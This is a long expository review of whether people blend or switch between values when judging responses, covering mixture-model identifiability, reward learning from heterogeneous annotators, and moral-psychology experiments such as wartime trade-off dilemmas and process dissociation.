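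Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, turned the condition into a statistical test. They had seven language models compare every pair among 50 items many times in each of four tasks: picking the funnier joke, choosing whom a runaway car should hit, and judging city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They then tested whether the choices violated the condition by more than noise around a single ordering could explain. The test rejected a single ordering in nearly every case, even when they held the wording and the order of the options fixed. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

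Chawla and colleagues explain such cycles by a mixture of several consistent orderings, which is a form of switching, but their own results give reasons to be careful about this explanation. In eight of the 29 combinations of chooser and task, the fitted mixture put essentially all its weight on one class, even though the researchers report violations for every model and task. Something other than a mixture must have caused at least some of these violations. For one model, OLMo 3 7B, the fitted mixture had the equivalent of almost five classes for judgments about which city has more people, which involve no conflict of values.

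A blender could fail the test too. W and X differ in only one respect, so they are easy to compare, and a blender might make fewer mistakes on that pair than on W and Y. Chawla and colleagues mention correlated noise of this kind as another explanation in the literature. A violation is evidence against a model that gives each response one score with independent noise, but it doesn't rule out all forms of blending.

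There are also cases between blending and switching. Suppose a person always weighs both values, but half the time gives honesty 0.75 and kindness 0.25, and half the time the reverse. This person picks Z over X 69% of the time. Switching is the extreme case, in which the weights jump between 1 and 0. So a rate between 61% and 73% could come from one person whose weights vary moderately or from a population of blenders and switchers.

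### Camps of people and changes of mind

Now suppose that nobody switches, and that half the population always judges by honesty and the other half by kindness. For any single choice, the average over the two groups is the same as the average over a switcher's occasions, so the totals are identical. Only repeated judgments by the same person can distinguish the two cases.

| | Blenders | Switchers | Two camps |
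|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Z over X | 73% | 61% | 61% |
| Z from all three | 58% | 27% | 27% |
| Same person gives the same answer twice on X and Y | 50% | 50% | 96% |

The last row follows from the first formulas. A member of the honesty camp picks X with probability 0.98, so two answers agree with probability 0.98² + 0.02², or about 0.96. A switcher draws the deciding value again each time, so the second answer is unrelated to the first. Repeating the choice between X and Y separates camps from switchers and blenders, but separating switchers from blenders requires Z or W.

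Mistaking one arrangement for another can change what a model learns. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes an experiment by Dumoulin and colleagues that compared one rater, who liked short and long texts but not medium-length ones, with two raters, one who liked short texts and one who liked long ones. Models trained on the single rater's preferences behaved very differently from models trained on the pair's.

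A dataset without annotator identities can't contain the last row of the table. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a related result, that without such information no estimator of a standard type can reliably recover how much score gaps vary between people. Even with identities, the interval between repeats matters. If someone judges by honesty all morning and by kindness all afternoon, a researcher who asks the same question twice in the morning would wrongly conclude that they always judge by honesty.

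### What the theorems require

A model is identifiable if no two sets of parameters produce the same choice probabilities. Researchers have proved several theorems about when mixtures are identifiable. The theorems assume unlimited data, so they don't account for sampling error.

A theorem in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) implies that even two classes are not always identifiable from pairs alone, however many options there are. But Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models is *generically* identifiable if there are at least five options and we know the exact rate at which people prefer each option to every other. "Generically" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a mixture with randomly drawn parameters would almost surely be identifiable.

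Five is a natural threshold because it is the smallest number of options that gives more pairwise rates than unknowns. Five options give ten rates and nine unknowns, which are four score gaps for each of the two classes and one class share. Four options give six rates and seven unknowns. Having more rates than unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution, and the proof needed algebraic geometry and computer algebra.

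Full rankings contain more information because every position in a ranking comes from the same person. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) established most of what is known about them.

| Data | Classes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair among n options | 2 | Exceptions exist for any n, but identifiable generically from n = 5 |
| Full rankings of m options | 2 | Identifiable without exception from m = 4 |
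| Full rankings of m options | k | Exceptions exist whenever m ≤ 2k − 1 |
| Full rankings of m ≥ 6 options | k | Identifiable generically if k is at most ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋! |

In the last row, ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and ! means factorial, so rankings of eight options can support up to 3! = 6 classes. For pairs, the theorem of Zhang and colleagues covers no more than two classes, and many questions about these mixtures remain open, according to the 2026 review of the Bradley-Terry model.

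*Sharp analysis of EM for learning mixtures of pairwise differences* (2023) gives an example of what can go wrong with three groups. Suppose the groups are equally large and differ only in how they score responses M and N.

| | First explanation: M, N | Second explanation: M, N |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Group 2 | 3, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Group 3 | 2, 4 | 3, 4 |

In both explanations the scores for M are 1, 2 and 3, the scores for N are 2, 3 and 4, and N's leads over M are 0, 1 and 2. Every comparison therefore has the same set of score gaps under both explanations, and so the same choice probabilities. But the group that gives N its highest score also gives M its highest score only in the second explanation. Having more people compare the same pairs would not show which explanation is right.

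An example from Li and colleagues shows the same difficulty in a simpler form. Half of a population ranks four responses A, B, C, D and the other half ranks them B, A, D, C. Rankings of only two or three of these responses at a time would look the same if the population were instead split evenly between A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. Short rankings show that people are evenly divided over A and B and over C and D, but not whether those who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. In Li and colleagues' simulations, a mixture trained on pairs identified the classes no better than chance when there were three or four classes.

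Li and colleagues prove that adding enough chatbot-written responses to each ranking makes the mixture identifiable. But the theorem concerns the probabilities of all possible rankings, including those that put added responses near the top. Their method puts every added response at the bottom without asking anyone, so the annotators haven't supplied the extra information the theorem requires.

Zhao and colleagues applied their result to an earlier mixture model by Gormley and Murphy, which divided Irish voters into four blocs using rankings of five candidates. A model with four blocs needs at least eight candidates to avoid the exceptions in the third row, and the generic theorem doesn't cover five candidates either, so another set of blocs might fit the votes equally well. The published blocs could still be right, but this is a good reason not to treat them as facts about the electorate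 without further evidence.

Chatbot data fits the theorems' conditions less well than election data does. The theorems for pairs assume a fixed list of options and a known rate for every pair, but most prompts have their own responses, which only a few people compare. Reward models get around this by learning features that responses to different prompts share, but this requires further assumptions. Fitting can also fail even when a model is identifiable. In the 2023 paper's experiments on two groups with exactly opposite tastes, EM found the right scores when it started near them but often failed from a random start.

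These theorems assume that a mixture generated the data. They establish when we can recover the classes, if there are any, so a researcher can't cite them as evidence that people switch.

### Turning the factors

Latent-factor models have a different problem. Suppose we replace honesty and kindness with their sum, which we might call "overall quality", and their difference, which we might call "bluntness". For any weights on the original pair, there are weights on the new pair that give every response the same total:

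w_h · honesty + w_k · kindness = ((w_h + w_k)/2) · (honesty + kindness) + ((w_h − w_k)/2) · (honesty − kindness)

So no choice is evidence for one description over the other. Statisticians use the term rotation for changing from one to the other, because it turns the axes of the map on which the responses lie.

Redescribing the values can completely change the attribution. When a blender compares X and Y, honesty contributes +2 and kindness −2, so we would say the person is torn. In the new description, X and Y are equal in overall quality, and bluntness has zero weight because the person weighs honesty and kindness equally. Both contributions are 0, so we would say the person is indifferent.

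Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) state in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* that if each judge in such a model compares enough pairs repeatedly, the data determine that judge's score for every item, up to a constant. The data don't determine how to divide the scores into factors, so Yu and colleagues settle this by convention: the first factor is the average of all the judges' scores, and the remaining factors must be at right angles to it and to each other. This gives a unique answer, apart from the signs of the remaining factors. The convention is sensible for finding a consensus, but there is no reason to expect a person's values to lie at right angles.

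Ratings or written descriptions can fix a factor model's axes, since a factor defined by people's ratings of honesty can't be rotated into one for bluntness. The researcher then has to choose which values to include. Mixture models don't allow this kind of rotation, although the numbering of their classes is arbitrary.

### A weak preference or a conflicted one?

People split evenly over X and Y, which each have a large advantage that the other lacks, but they would also split evenly over two nearly identical responses. A dataset with only one label per pair doesn't distinguish the two cases. Slightly improving one response wouldn't distinguish them either, because under blending an extra point of honesty raises that response's share from 50% to 62% in both cases. Testing a response that combined the advantages would distinguish them, because a response that scored 4 on both values would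 beat X 88% of the time, whereas two nearly identical responses have no separate advantages to combine.

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, try to infer the strength of preferences from ordinary labels. Standard DPO gives every pair the same strength, β, so that the probability of the observed choice is σ(β · Δr), where Δr is the chatbot's implied score gap. MixDPO draws β from a distribution and learns the distribution during training, which means minimising

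−log E[σ(β · Δr)],

where E is the average over possible values of β. It improved overall performance by 11.2 points for one of the two chatbots tested, and when a dataset's preferences were homogeneous the learned distribution shrank towards a single strength.

This is a reasonable way to train a chatbot, but the learned strengths are hard to interpret. Suppose the gap is 1, and half of people choose with strength 0.2 and half with strength 2. Together they pick the better response 72% of the time, and so would a population in which everyone had a strength of 0.92. Only the pattern across many pairs could distinguish the two populations, and only if the model has the right gaps. MixDPO's strengths are also always positive, so it can't represent two annotators who want opposite things and would have to treat their disagreement as a small gap.

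Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) identify the underlying problem in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*. In their model, a rater's scale multiplies the difference in reward. Doubling the scale and halving the difference leaves every probability unchanged, so the data cannot separate the two unless the researcher fixes part of the scale in advance. The same problem affects one of MixDPO's measures of success, the gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected responses. That gap could grow because the learned strengths had fallen, even if prediction had not improved.

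Repeated judgments by known judges solve part of this problem. Yu and colleagues estimate each judge's sensitivity (how strongly the judge follows the consensus) separately from the judge's disagreements with it. In their example, a coding expert and two generalists compare a terse but correct answer with a polished one that contains a fatal bug. The expert prefers the correct answer 62% of the time, and each generalist 15%. Low sensitivity can move a judge's rate towards 50% but not past it, so the expert must have different preferences from the generalists. The method still can't tell a judge who is torn over a pair from one who doesn't care, because both have a gap of zero.

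Better data doesn't help if the method discards the distinction. Pan, Yu and colleagues, in *FGD-Align*, start with graded verdicts on separate criteria, such as "A is clearly better" on truthfulness. They convert each verdict into a number from 0 to 1, with a clear win becoming about 0.9, a clear loss 0.1 and a tie 0.5, and then average over annotators and criteria. If two criteria have equal weight, a response that clearly wins on one and clearly loses on the other gets 0.5, as does a response that ties on both, so the training target is the same for conflict and indifference. One of their measures also rewards a chatbot for giving probabilities near 50% whenever annotators disagree. Such pairs make up 39% of one dataset they used and 24% of another.

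### How many classes?

The data also rarely determine how many classes a mixture model should have. Shen and colleagues let the researcher set the number. Others compare models by how well they fit, with a penalty for each extra parameter, but the number chosen then depends on the penalty.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 judgments, and adding a fourth class requires ten more parameters and raises the log-likelihood by 30. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) subtracts 1 per added parameter, or 10 in total, so the model with four classes scores better. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) subtracts half the logarithm of the number of judgments per added parameter, which is about 4.6 each or 46 in total, so the model with three classes scores better. Neither result is a mistake, because AIC is designed for good prediction and BIC for finding the true model among the candidates, assuming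 it is there.

Bayesian methods estimate the number of classes along with the model's other parameters, but the result can depend on the researcher's prior assumptions. *Modeling Preferences* (2023) fitted such a model to people's preferences among kinds of sushi. The model predicted less variation in ratings than people showed, probably because its prior strongly favoured few clusters. The researchers accepted this because they wanted interpretable results. Chawla and colleagues also used a prior that favours few classes, and estimated the equivalent of 2.57 classes for human answers to the dilemmas about the runaway car. In tests on simulated data, their method worked well with up to four classes but less well with five, which casts some doubt on the estimates near five that they report for several language models.

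If people's weights vary continuously, there is no true number of classes. A larger dataset will usually support more classes, each covering a smaller range of weights. The researcher's choice of how many to use can then affect whose preferences count. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that if a system counts every component equally, a perspective gains influence when the researcher splits it in two, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

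### Collecting better evidence

The most direct remedy is to ask the same person more than once. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate how many repeats are needed to rank options by people's average scores. One comparison per person is not enough, however many people take part, because it reveals only the average of their choice probabilities. With the best methods, the number of repeats grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average score to be detected. Halving Δ therefore adds a fixed number of repeats with these methods, but quadruples the number that a simpler method needs.

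The calculation requires the same person to judge the same comparison repeatedly, and few datasets come close to providing this. One release of Arena data had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three each on average. The calculation also assumes that repeats are independent. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which would make switchers look like members of a camp. A researcher could wait longer between repeats or reword the responses, but the person's values may change during a longer wait, and rewording may change the comparison.

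Compromise options such as Z test blending more directly. An experiment on wartime dilemmas, discussed in the next section, used them this way. If Z scored 2 on each value instead of 3, both formulas would predict 50% against X, and only a choice among all three options would distinguish the formulas. The values must also strongly favor opposite options. With the original scores and a known scale, about 110 judgments of Z against X would usually be enough to distinguish 73% from 61%. If we divide all the scores by ten, the predictions become 52.50% and 52.47%, and the same test would need over 30 million judgments. This is because the logistic function is nearly straight for small gaps, so averaging before or after applying it gives almost the same result. Even a large dataset of similar responses may therefore contain very little evidence about whether people blend or switch.

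If people rate each response on each value, a researcher can put the differences in ratings into both formulas and see which better predicts people's choices. But people who like a response overall tend to rate it higher on everything (the halo effect), which would hide some of the conflicts between values. People can also rate a response as cold even if its coldness didn't affect their choice.

"No preference" answers and strength scales are easy to collect and can help distinguish blenders from switchers. When blenders compare X and Y, the values cancel, so they should often report no preference. Switchers should rarely do so, because whichever value decides gives a clear winner. Both groups split evenly between X and Y, but switchers should report a strong preference each time. Members of the two camps would too, so the researcher still needs to repeat the question to tell them from switchers.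 A single button for ties would also combine people who are torn with people who are indifferent or tired. Separate buttons for "equally good in every way" and "each better in some way" would at least let people report the difference.

Wu and Bodhwani warn that a class or factor inferred by a model isn't necessarily a real value or social group just because it predicts choices well. They recommend checking whether it is stable when the model is refitted to resampled data, whether it generalizes to new questions, and whether it predicts anything beyond what simple descriptors or a few of the person's earlier answers predict. These checks eliminate classes and factors that are accidents of one sample, but they are less good at eliminating a wrong model that fits consistently. For example, the mixture fitted earlier to 100 people who all weighed honesty, kindness and usefulness would give kindness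 a tiny share in sample after sample.

Wu and Bodhwani also want researchers to check the names of components with people instead of relying on numerical separation. The simplest way is to show people examples and ask whether "kindness" describes them, but people may accept a plausible name for a component that reflects length or formatting. A more demanding test would be to write new pairs of responses that differ in kindness and little else, and see whether people with a high weight on that component choose the kinder response.

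## Whether people weigh values together or let one decide

Psychologists have run some of the tests that preference datasets lack. The most direct evidence that people weigh values together comes from an experiment that offered participants compromises. This matters because people forced to choose between two extremes can make the same choice whether they weigh their values or let one decide.

### A war that allows compromise

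Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, asked 1,745 American adults how a country that is certain to win a war should end it. The country can fight with conventional weapons, which kills soldiers on both sides but almost no civilians. It can bomb enemy civilians, which saves soldiers by bringing surrender sooner. Or it can do some of each. In one version, 6 million soldiers will die without bombing, and killing 4 million civilians would save almost all of those soldiers.

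Participants said what they felt was morally right in 21 versions with different numbers. Fifteen included intermediate options, and the other six offered only the two extremes. Everyone answered all 21 under two framings. In the baseline framing, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the second, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

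Someone who cared only about civilians would never bomb, and someone who cared only about the number of deaths would always bomb as much as possible. A person who switched between these two values would choose one extreme or the other each time. But 71% of participants chose a compromise at least once, killing some civilians to save some of the soldiers. These choices were not mistakes, since in each framing 85% of those who compromised did so three or more times.

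### Testing for consistency

People who answered at random would also choose compromises, so Guzmán and colleagues checked whether each person's answers fitted together. They used the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), an economists' test of whether a series of choices could come from one stable ranking of outcomes. Suppose someone faces these two scenarios:

| | If 1 million civilians survive | If 2 million civilians survive |
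|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 4 million soldiers saved | **2 million soldiers saved (chosen)** |
| Scenario B | **3.75 million soldiers saved (chosen)** | 2.5 million soldiers saved |

In A, this person gives up 2 million soldiers to spare another million civilians. In B, the person refuses to give up 1.25 million soldiers to spare the same number of civilians. Nobody with a stable ranking would accept the larger loss and refuse the smaller one, so the two choices violate GARP. Across 21 scenarios, a person can commit up to 152 violations, some involving chains of three or more choices.

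The researchers compared participants with simulated ones. These are the results for the baseline framing:

| Group | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Simulated: consistent except for one random slip | 39% | 76% | 1 |
| Simulated: extreme choices, with compromises added by mistake | 39% | 62% | 3 |
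| Simulated: each answer copied from a random participant | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated: random answers | about 0% | 1% | 61 |

People who compromised were more consistent than simulated people who made a single mistake. This is hard to explain if the compromises were errors by people who really wanted an extreme.

### What the weights mean

Guzmán and colleagues also fitted a formula to the average answers. If c is the number of civilians spared and s the number of soldiers saved, the rightness of an outcome is

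v = α^(1/σ) · c^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · s^((σ−1)/σ),

where α is the weight on civilians and σ measures how strongly choices respond to the number of soldiers saved per civilian killed. The estimate of σ was close to 2 in every framing, which simplifies the formula to roughly √(αc) + √((1−α)s). The weight on civilians depended on who had consented to the war. The last column gives the share of soldiers that the simplified formula would save when each civilian death saves two soldiers.

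| Framing | Weight on civilians | Soldiers saved |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians supported the war | 0.49 | 68% |
| Neither group was willing | 0.61 | 56% |
| Soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 33% |

These weights describe an average respondent who may not resemble anyone in the study. If half the participants had always spared the civilians and half had always saved the soldiers, the average would also look like a compromise. The evidence that individuals weigh values together is that they consistently chose compromises themselves.

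The square roots also matter, because they make each additional million lives saved in a group count for less than the last, which favours a mixture. Someone who used a plain weighted sum, αc + (1−α)s, would always choose an extreme. With a weight of 0.61 on civilians, this person would refuse to bomb unless bombing saved more than 1.56 soldiers for each civilian it killed, and would then bomb as much as possible.

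People can weigh both values and still never compromise. In the study, 367 people gave the same extreme answer in every scenario under both framings. They may have cared about only one group. But no scenario involved more than seven soldiers per civilian, so someone who gave civilians a weight of 0.9 and soldiers 0.1 would also have refused to bomb every time. Guzmán and colleagues acknowledge that these people's answers fit either theory.

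### The dispute with Greene

The experiment tested the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory. Greene's best-known example is the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley would save five others. *On the Wrong Track* (Kahane, 2012) divides the theory into the claim that automatic processes produce deontological judgments, such as that pushing is wrong, and the claim that controlled reasoning produces utilitarian ones, such as that saving five people justifies it. In 2012 Greene and Fiery Cushman suggested that the emotional alarm against harming someone works as an absolute demand, which people cannot weigh against other values. They called the idea speculative and asked for tests. Guzmán and colleagues concluded that the compromises refute it.

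Greene replied in a 2023 letter in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that the dual-process theory doesn't rule out compromises. The letter cited earlier work that already allowed for blending. In *Integrative Moral Judgment*, Shenhav and Greene (2014) put 35 people in a brain scanner and gave them 48 dilemmas. For each dilemma, a person answered one of three questions: which option would produce better results, which they would feel worse about doing, or which was more morally acceptable. Shenhav and Greene then predicted each person's acceptability ratings from other people's average answers to the first two questions. Both averages helped predict the ratings, with coefficients of +0.60 for better results and −0.30 for feeling worse.

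This supports the claim that both considerations affect moral judgment, but it doesn't show that they affect the same judgment. A person who judged by results in some dilemmas and by feelings in others would also produce two non-zero coefficients. The scans offer some further support, because the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that helps combine values in economic decisions, was more active during overall judgments than during either of the narrower ones. In *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, Hu and Jiang (2014) propose instead that the region regulates emotion.

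In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that Greene had missed their point, which was that the dual-process theory can't explain compromises that are also consistent with each other. In the 2014 version, emotion and reasoning are "integrated", but the theory doesn't specify how many civilians should die when the two conflict, or why people's answers should satisfy GARP.

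Guzmán and colleagues are right that Greene's theory doesn't predict the consistency, but it is less clear that the consistency proves people were weighing anything. The researchers argue that no inflexible rule could produce compromises that respect GARP, and that deliberate reasoning couldn't either, because a person would have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons. But someone who always sacrificed half the civilians would pass the test, apart from rounding, without remembering any earlier answer. So would someone who made sure that 2 million civilians survived wherever possible and then saved as many soldiers as they could. This second person never trades one group against the other, because they consider only civilians up to that limit and only soldiers after it.

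Neither rule fits the whole sample. On average, people saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. The first rule would keep that share constant, and the second would lower it for a given number of soldiers at risk. Some of the consistent compromisers may still have followed such rules, but nobody has yet counted how many.

The wider theory is also in dispute. According to Dale and Gawronski, in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, many cognitive scientists have rejected it on empirical grounds, and *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* is a recent critique of it. Kahane's objection matters most for attribution. People who approve of pushing the man usually think it is merely permissible, whereas a utilitarian would think it is required. They seem to be acting on a duty to save people, which is a different value from maximizing welfare. A researcher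 who labels their verdict "utilitarian" because it fits the theory may therefore miss the value behind it.

### Measuring two inclinations separately

A person's verdict on the footbridge dilemma doesn't show how much they cared about not harming the man or about saving the five. People high in psychopathy are more willing to push. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, think this is probably because such people care less about harming the man, not because they care more about saving the five.

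In 2013 Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski adapted process dissociation, a method from memory research, to separate concern for outcomes from adherence to the rule against killing. The method compares dilemmas in which these considerations conflict with dilemmas in which they agree. *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* gives the example of townspeople hiding from soldiers while a baby is about to cry. In the conflicting ("incongruent") version, the soldiers will murder everyone unless someone smothers the baby. In the "congruent" version, the soldiers will only force the townspeople to do hard labour, so both considerations count against smothering the baby.

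The method calculates a utilitarian score U and a deontological score D from how often a person rejects the harm:

U = P(reject | congruent) − P(reject | incongruent)

D = P(reject | incongruent) / (1 − U)

| | Rejects harm, congruent | Rejects harm, incongruent | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 80% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Second person | 95% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.91 |

An ordinary set of dilemmas contains only incongruent ones, so these two people would look identical. Process dissociation shows that both inclinations are stronger in the second person and happen to balance each other.

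The model behind the equations is a switching model, although the result sounds like evidence for blending. On each dilemma, concern for outcomes determines the response with probability U. If it does not, the rule against harm determines it with probability D. If neither does, the person accepts the harm. The method therefore finds two inclinations in a person but attributes each response to at most one, much as a mixed-membership model does. It can't test that assumption, because solving for the two unknowns uses both equations and leaves no data to check the model against. For example, suppose someone adds up both considerations, and the total against the harm is 1.39 in congruent dilemmas and 0 in incongruent ones. Under the logistic rule, that person would reject the harm in 80% of congruent dilemmas and 50% of incongruent ones, and would get the same scores as the first person in the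 table.

### The CNI model

In the usual dilemmas, the utilitarian option is to act and the deontological option is to do nothing, so a person who just dislikes intervening will seem to be following a deontological principle. The CNI model adds dilemmas in which a moral norm requires action. In one set, the reader imagines directing a hospital where a foreign student has caught a contagious virus. In some versions, the reader decides whether to give the student a medicine that would stop the virus from spreading but kill the student. In others, the reader decides whether to take the student out of quarantine for life-saving treatment at the risk of spreading the virus. The versions also differ in whether the virus is deadly to others or merely unpleasant.

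The model has three parameters: C for sensitivity to consequences, N for sensitivity to norms and I for a general preference for inaction. A person judges by consequences with probability C. Otherwise they judge by norms with probability N, and if they use neither, they do nothing with probability I. The table gives the probabilities of acting, where A stands for (1−C)(1−N)(1−I). The last column uses C = 0.12, N = 0.25 and I = 0.45, the values that *More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction* reports for all its participants.

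| Dilemma | Probability of acting | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids action, benefits exceed costs | C + A | 0.48 |
| Norm forbids action, costs exceed benefits | A | 0.36 |
| Norm requires action, benefits exceed costs | C + (1−C)N + A | 0.70 |
| Norm requires action, costs exceed benefits | (1−C)N + A | 0.58 |

Taken literally, the parameter estimates mean that consequences decided 12% of these responses, norms decided 22%, and a general leaning towards action or inaction decided the other 66%. Gawronski and Ng warn against this reading because they think the parameters summarize patterns of response and imply nothing about the mental processes behind them. The order of the model's steps is also arbitrary, since the model fits the data equally well with norms placed before consequences. Reversing the order can change the estimates, but when researchers reanalysed the original experiments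 this way, all the results held.

Gawronski and Ng review 67 studies with 16,532 participants. People asked whether they would perform an action are less sensitive to norms and have a stronger preference for inaction than people asked whether the action is acceptable. The two effects cancel out in ordinary trolley dilemmas, so the verdicts look the same even though different considerations produced them. This result is directly relevant to how developers word their instructions. Saying that outcomes "might" happen instead of "will" happen lowers sensitivity to consequences but has no reliable effect on sensitivity to norms or preference for inaction.

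The critics have mostly attacked the measurements. Kunnari, Sundvall and Laakasuo (2020), in *Challenges in Process Dissociation Measures for Moral Cognition*, generated random answers and found some of the same correlations between scores that earlier researchers had cited as evidence for two separate processes. These correlations arise because the formula for D includes U. In a real sample of 1,010 people, the scores were also too unreliable for comparing individuals. The method also gives every dilemma equal weight, although one involves killing the young Hitler to prevent a world war and another involves choosing whom to hit with a car.

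Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin have raised other problems with the CNI model. Participants often disagree with the researchers about which option a norm favours or which has the better consequences. The model also can't estimate a preference for inaction unless some people choose options that both norms and consequences oppose. *CAN Algorithm* adds that 24 dilemmas are too few to score an individual. Results were more encouraging in a later study, in which the same people took the test twice, a month apart. Their scores correlated at 0.81 for C and 0.84 for N, but only 0.41 for I.

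The evidence that norms and consequences both affect moral verdicts is therefore fairly good. Neither method can establish that they affect the same verdict.

Studies of blame come closer to testing whether people weigh values together, because they ask for a rating instead of a choice. *Moral judgment as information processing* (Guglielmo, 2015) describes an experiment in which Cushman varied whether a sculpture student wanted to burn a partner, expected to burn them, and actually did so. All three raised blame, and the effect of the student's state of mind did not depend on the outcome, as an additive model would predict. But these are facts about a case, not competing values, and average ratings can hide people who attend to only one of the facts.

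### Deciding by one reason

Other psychologists have proposed that people avoid weighing altogether. In Amos Tversky's *Elimination by Aspects* (1972), a person picks one desirable feature, with a probability proportional to its importance, and discards every option that lacks it. The person then repeats this with other features until one option remains.

Suppose that in the story example the plain reply P has two features that the warm reply Q lacks, honesty with an importance of 3.5 and usefulness with an importance of 1. Q has kindness, also with an importance of 1. P wins whenever honesty or usefulness comes up first, which happens with probability 4.5/5.5, or 0.82, the same as when the person weighs all three values. But when one value decides, kindness has no influence on the judgments P wins and completely determines the ones Q wins.

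Tversky showed that when options have no features in common, elimination by aspects gives the same probabilities as the choice rule behind the Bradley-Terry model. A reward model that fits well is therefore no evidence that people add up their values. The two theories make different predictions when there are more than two options and some share features. If a near-copy of P were added to a choice between P and Q, it would mostly reduce choices of P under elimination by aspects, but would reduce choices of P and Q by the same proportion under the simpler rule.

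Under take-the-best, a stricter rule that Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein described in 1996, a person checks considerations in a fixed order of importance and stops at the first one on which the options differ. Someone who checks honesty, then kindness, then usefulness would choose P for its honesty, but would choose between two equally honest replies by their kindness. The deciding value changes from pair to pair, but not at random. Asked twice about P and Q, this person would give the same answer both times, so they would look like someone who always judges by honesty.

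Researchers classify people by giving them choices on which the rules disagree, such as an option that is better on the most important consideration and worse on all the others. They assign each person to the rule most likely to produce that person's answers, allowing for some errors. Arndt Bröder and colleagues found that more people fitted take-the-best when they had to pay for each piece of information or retrieve it from memory, while more fitted a weighing rule when all the information was free and visible.

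Most of these experiments asked for factual guesses, such as which of two options scores higher on some measure, so they are indirect evidence about values. Choices alone can also fail to reveal which method a person used. If three considerations are each either present or absent, a person who weighs them at 4, 2 and 1 will always choose as someone using take-the-best would, because 4 is more than 2 + 1. So researchers often record which information people look at and when they stop looking.

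### Can people say which values moved them?

People may not know how they reached a judgment, so asking them, though simpler, may not reveal it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The pair on the far right was chosen 40% of the time and the pair on the far left 12%. No one mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices with a plausible theory of why anyone would choose that way. Because honesty is a plausible reason for preferring P, a person might name it correctly without having observed its effect, or name it when they really preferred P because it came first.

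Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested explanations more directly in 2005. They showed people pairs of photographed faces, asked which was more attractive, and sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected. Most people didn't notice, and many gave reasons for the choice they hadn't made. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg did the same with a survey of moral opinions, secretly reversing two of each person's answers. 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of what they had just said. This "choice blindness" shows that a fluent explanation can be wrong about even the direction of a judgment, though not that most explanations are wrong when nobody has tampered with the answer.

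Some people can't give a reason for their moral judgments. *Effects of Money on Utilitarian and Deontological Inclinations in Moral Judgments* calls this moral dumbfounding and links it to Jonathan Haidt's view that moral judgments are mostly intuitive.

Self-reports may also exaggerate how much people weigh values together. Studies in the 1960s and 1970s compared the weights people said they used with weights estimated from their judgments, and found that people tended to overstate the weight of minor considerations and understate that of major ones. An annotator who says that honesty, kindness and usefulness all mattered may have decided almost entirely on honesty. Annotators' explanations partly match the features of the responses they chose, as one would expect if such reports are informative but unreliable.

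### Asking others to label the values

Another approach is to have other people identify the values. For the Touché23-ValueEval dataset, which Nailia Mirzakhmedova, Johannes Kiesel and colleagues released in 2023, annotators read more than 9,000 short arguments and marked one to five values behind each, using a list that the researchers grouped into 20 categories. The annotators often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was about 0.5.

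Annotators could give an argument several labels, so they didn't have to attribute it to a single value, and they evidently thought that many arguments appealed to more than one. But they were interpreting a text, which may not show what moved its author. An argument for a curfew might appeal to safety although its author mainly wants quiet. The labels also record only that a value is present, not how much weight it had or whether the author had to override another value. If an annotator had marked honesty, kindness and usefulness for the choice of P, the labels would not have shown that kindness counted against P.

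Disagreement between annotators is also ambiguous. If one marks safety and another marks tradition, the argument may rest on both values, or one annotator may have misread it. Asking each annotator to rate every value on a scale from "strongly against" to "strongly for" would distinguish these cases better than combining the lists of values they marked.

### When to expect blending and when to expect switching

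People are most likely to blend values when they can see all the relevant information at once, can satisfy each value to a degree, and treat none of the values as absolute. The war dilemma met the first two conditions, and its results suggest that most people treated no value as absolute, even when civilian lives were at stake. A rater comparing two short replies side by side is in a similar position. If one reply is a little more honest and the other a little kinder, a rater who notices both differences will probably use both.

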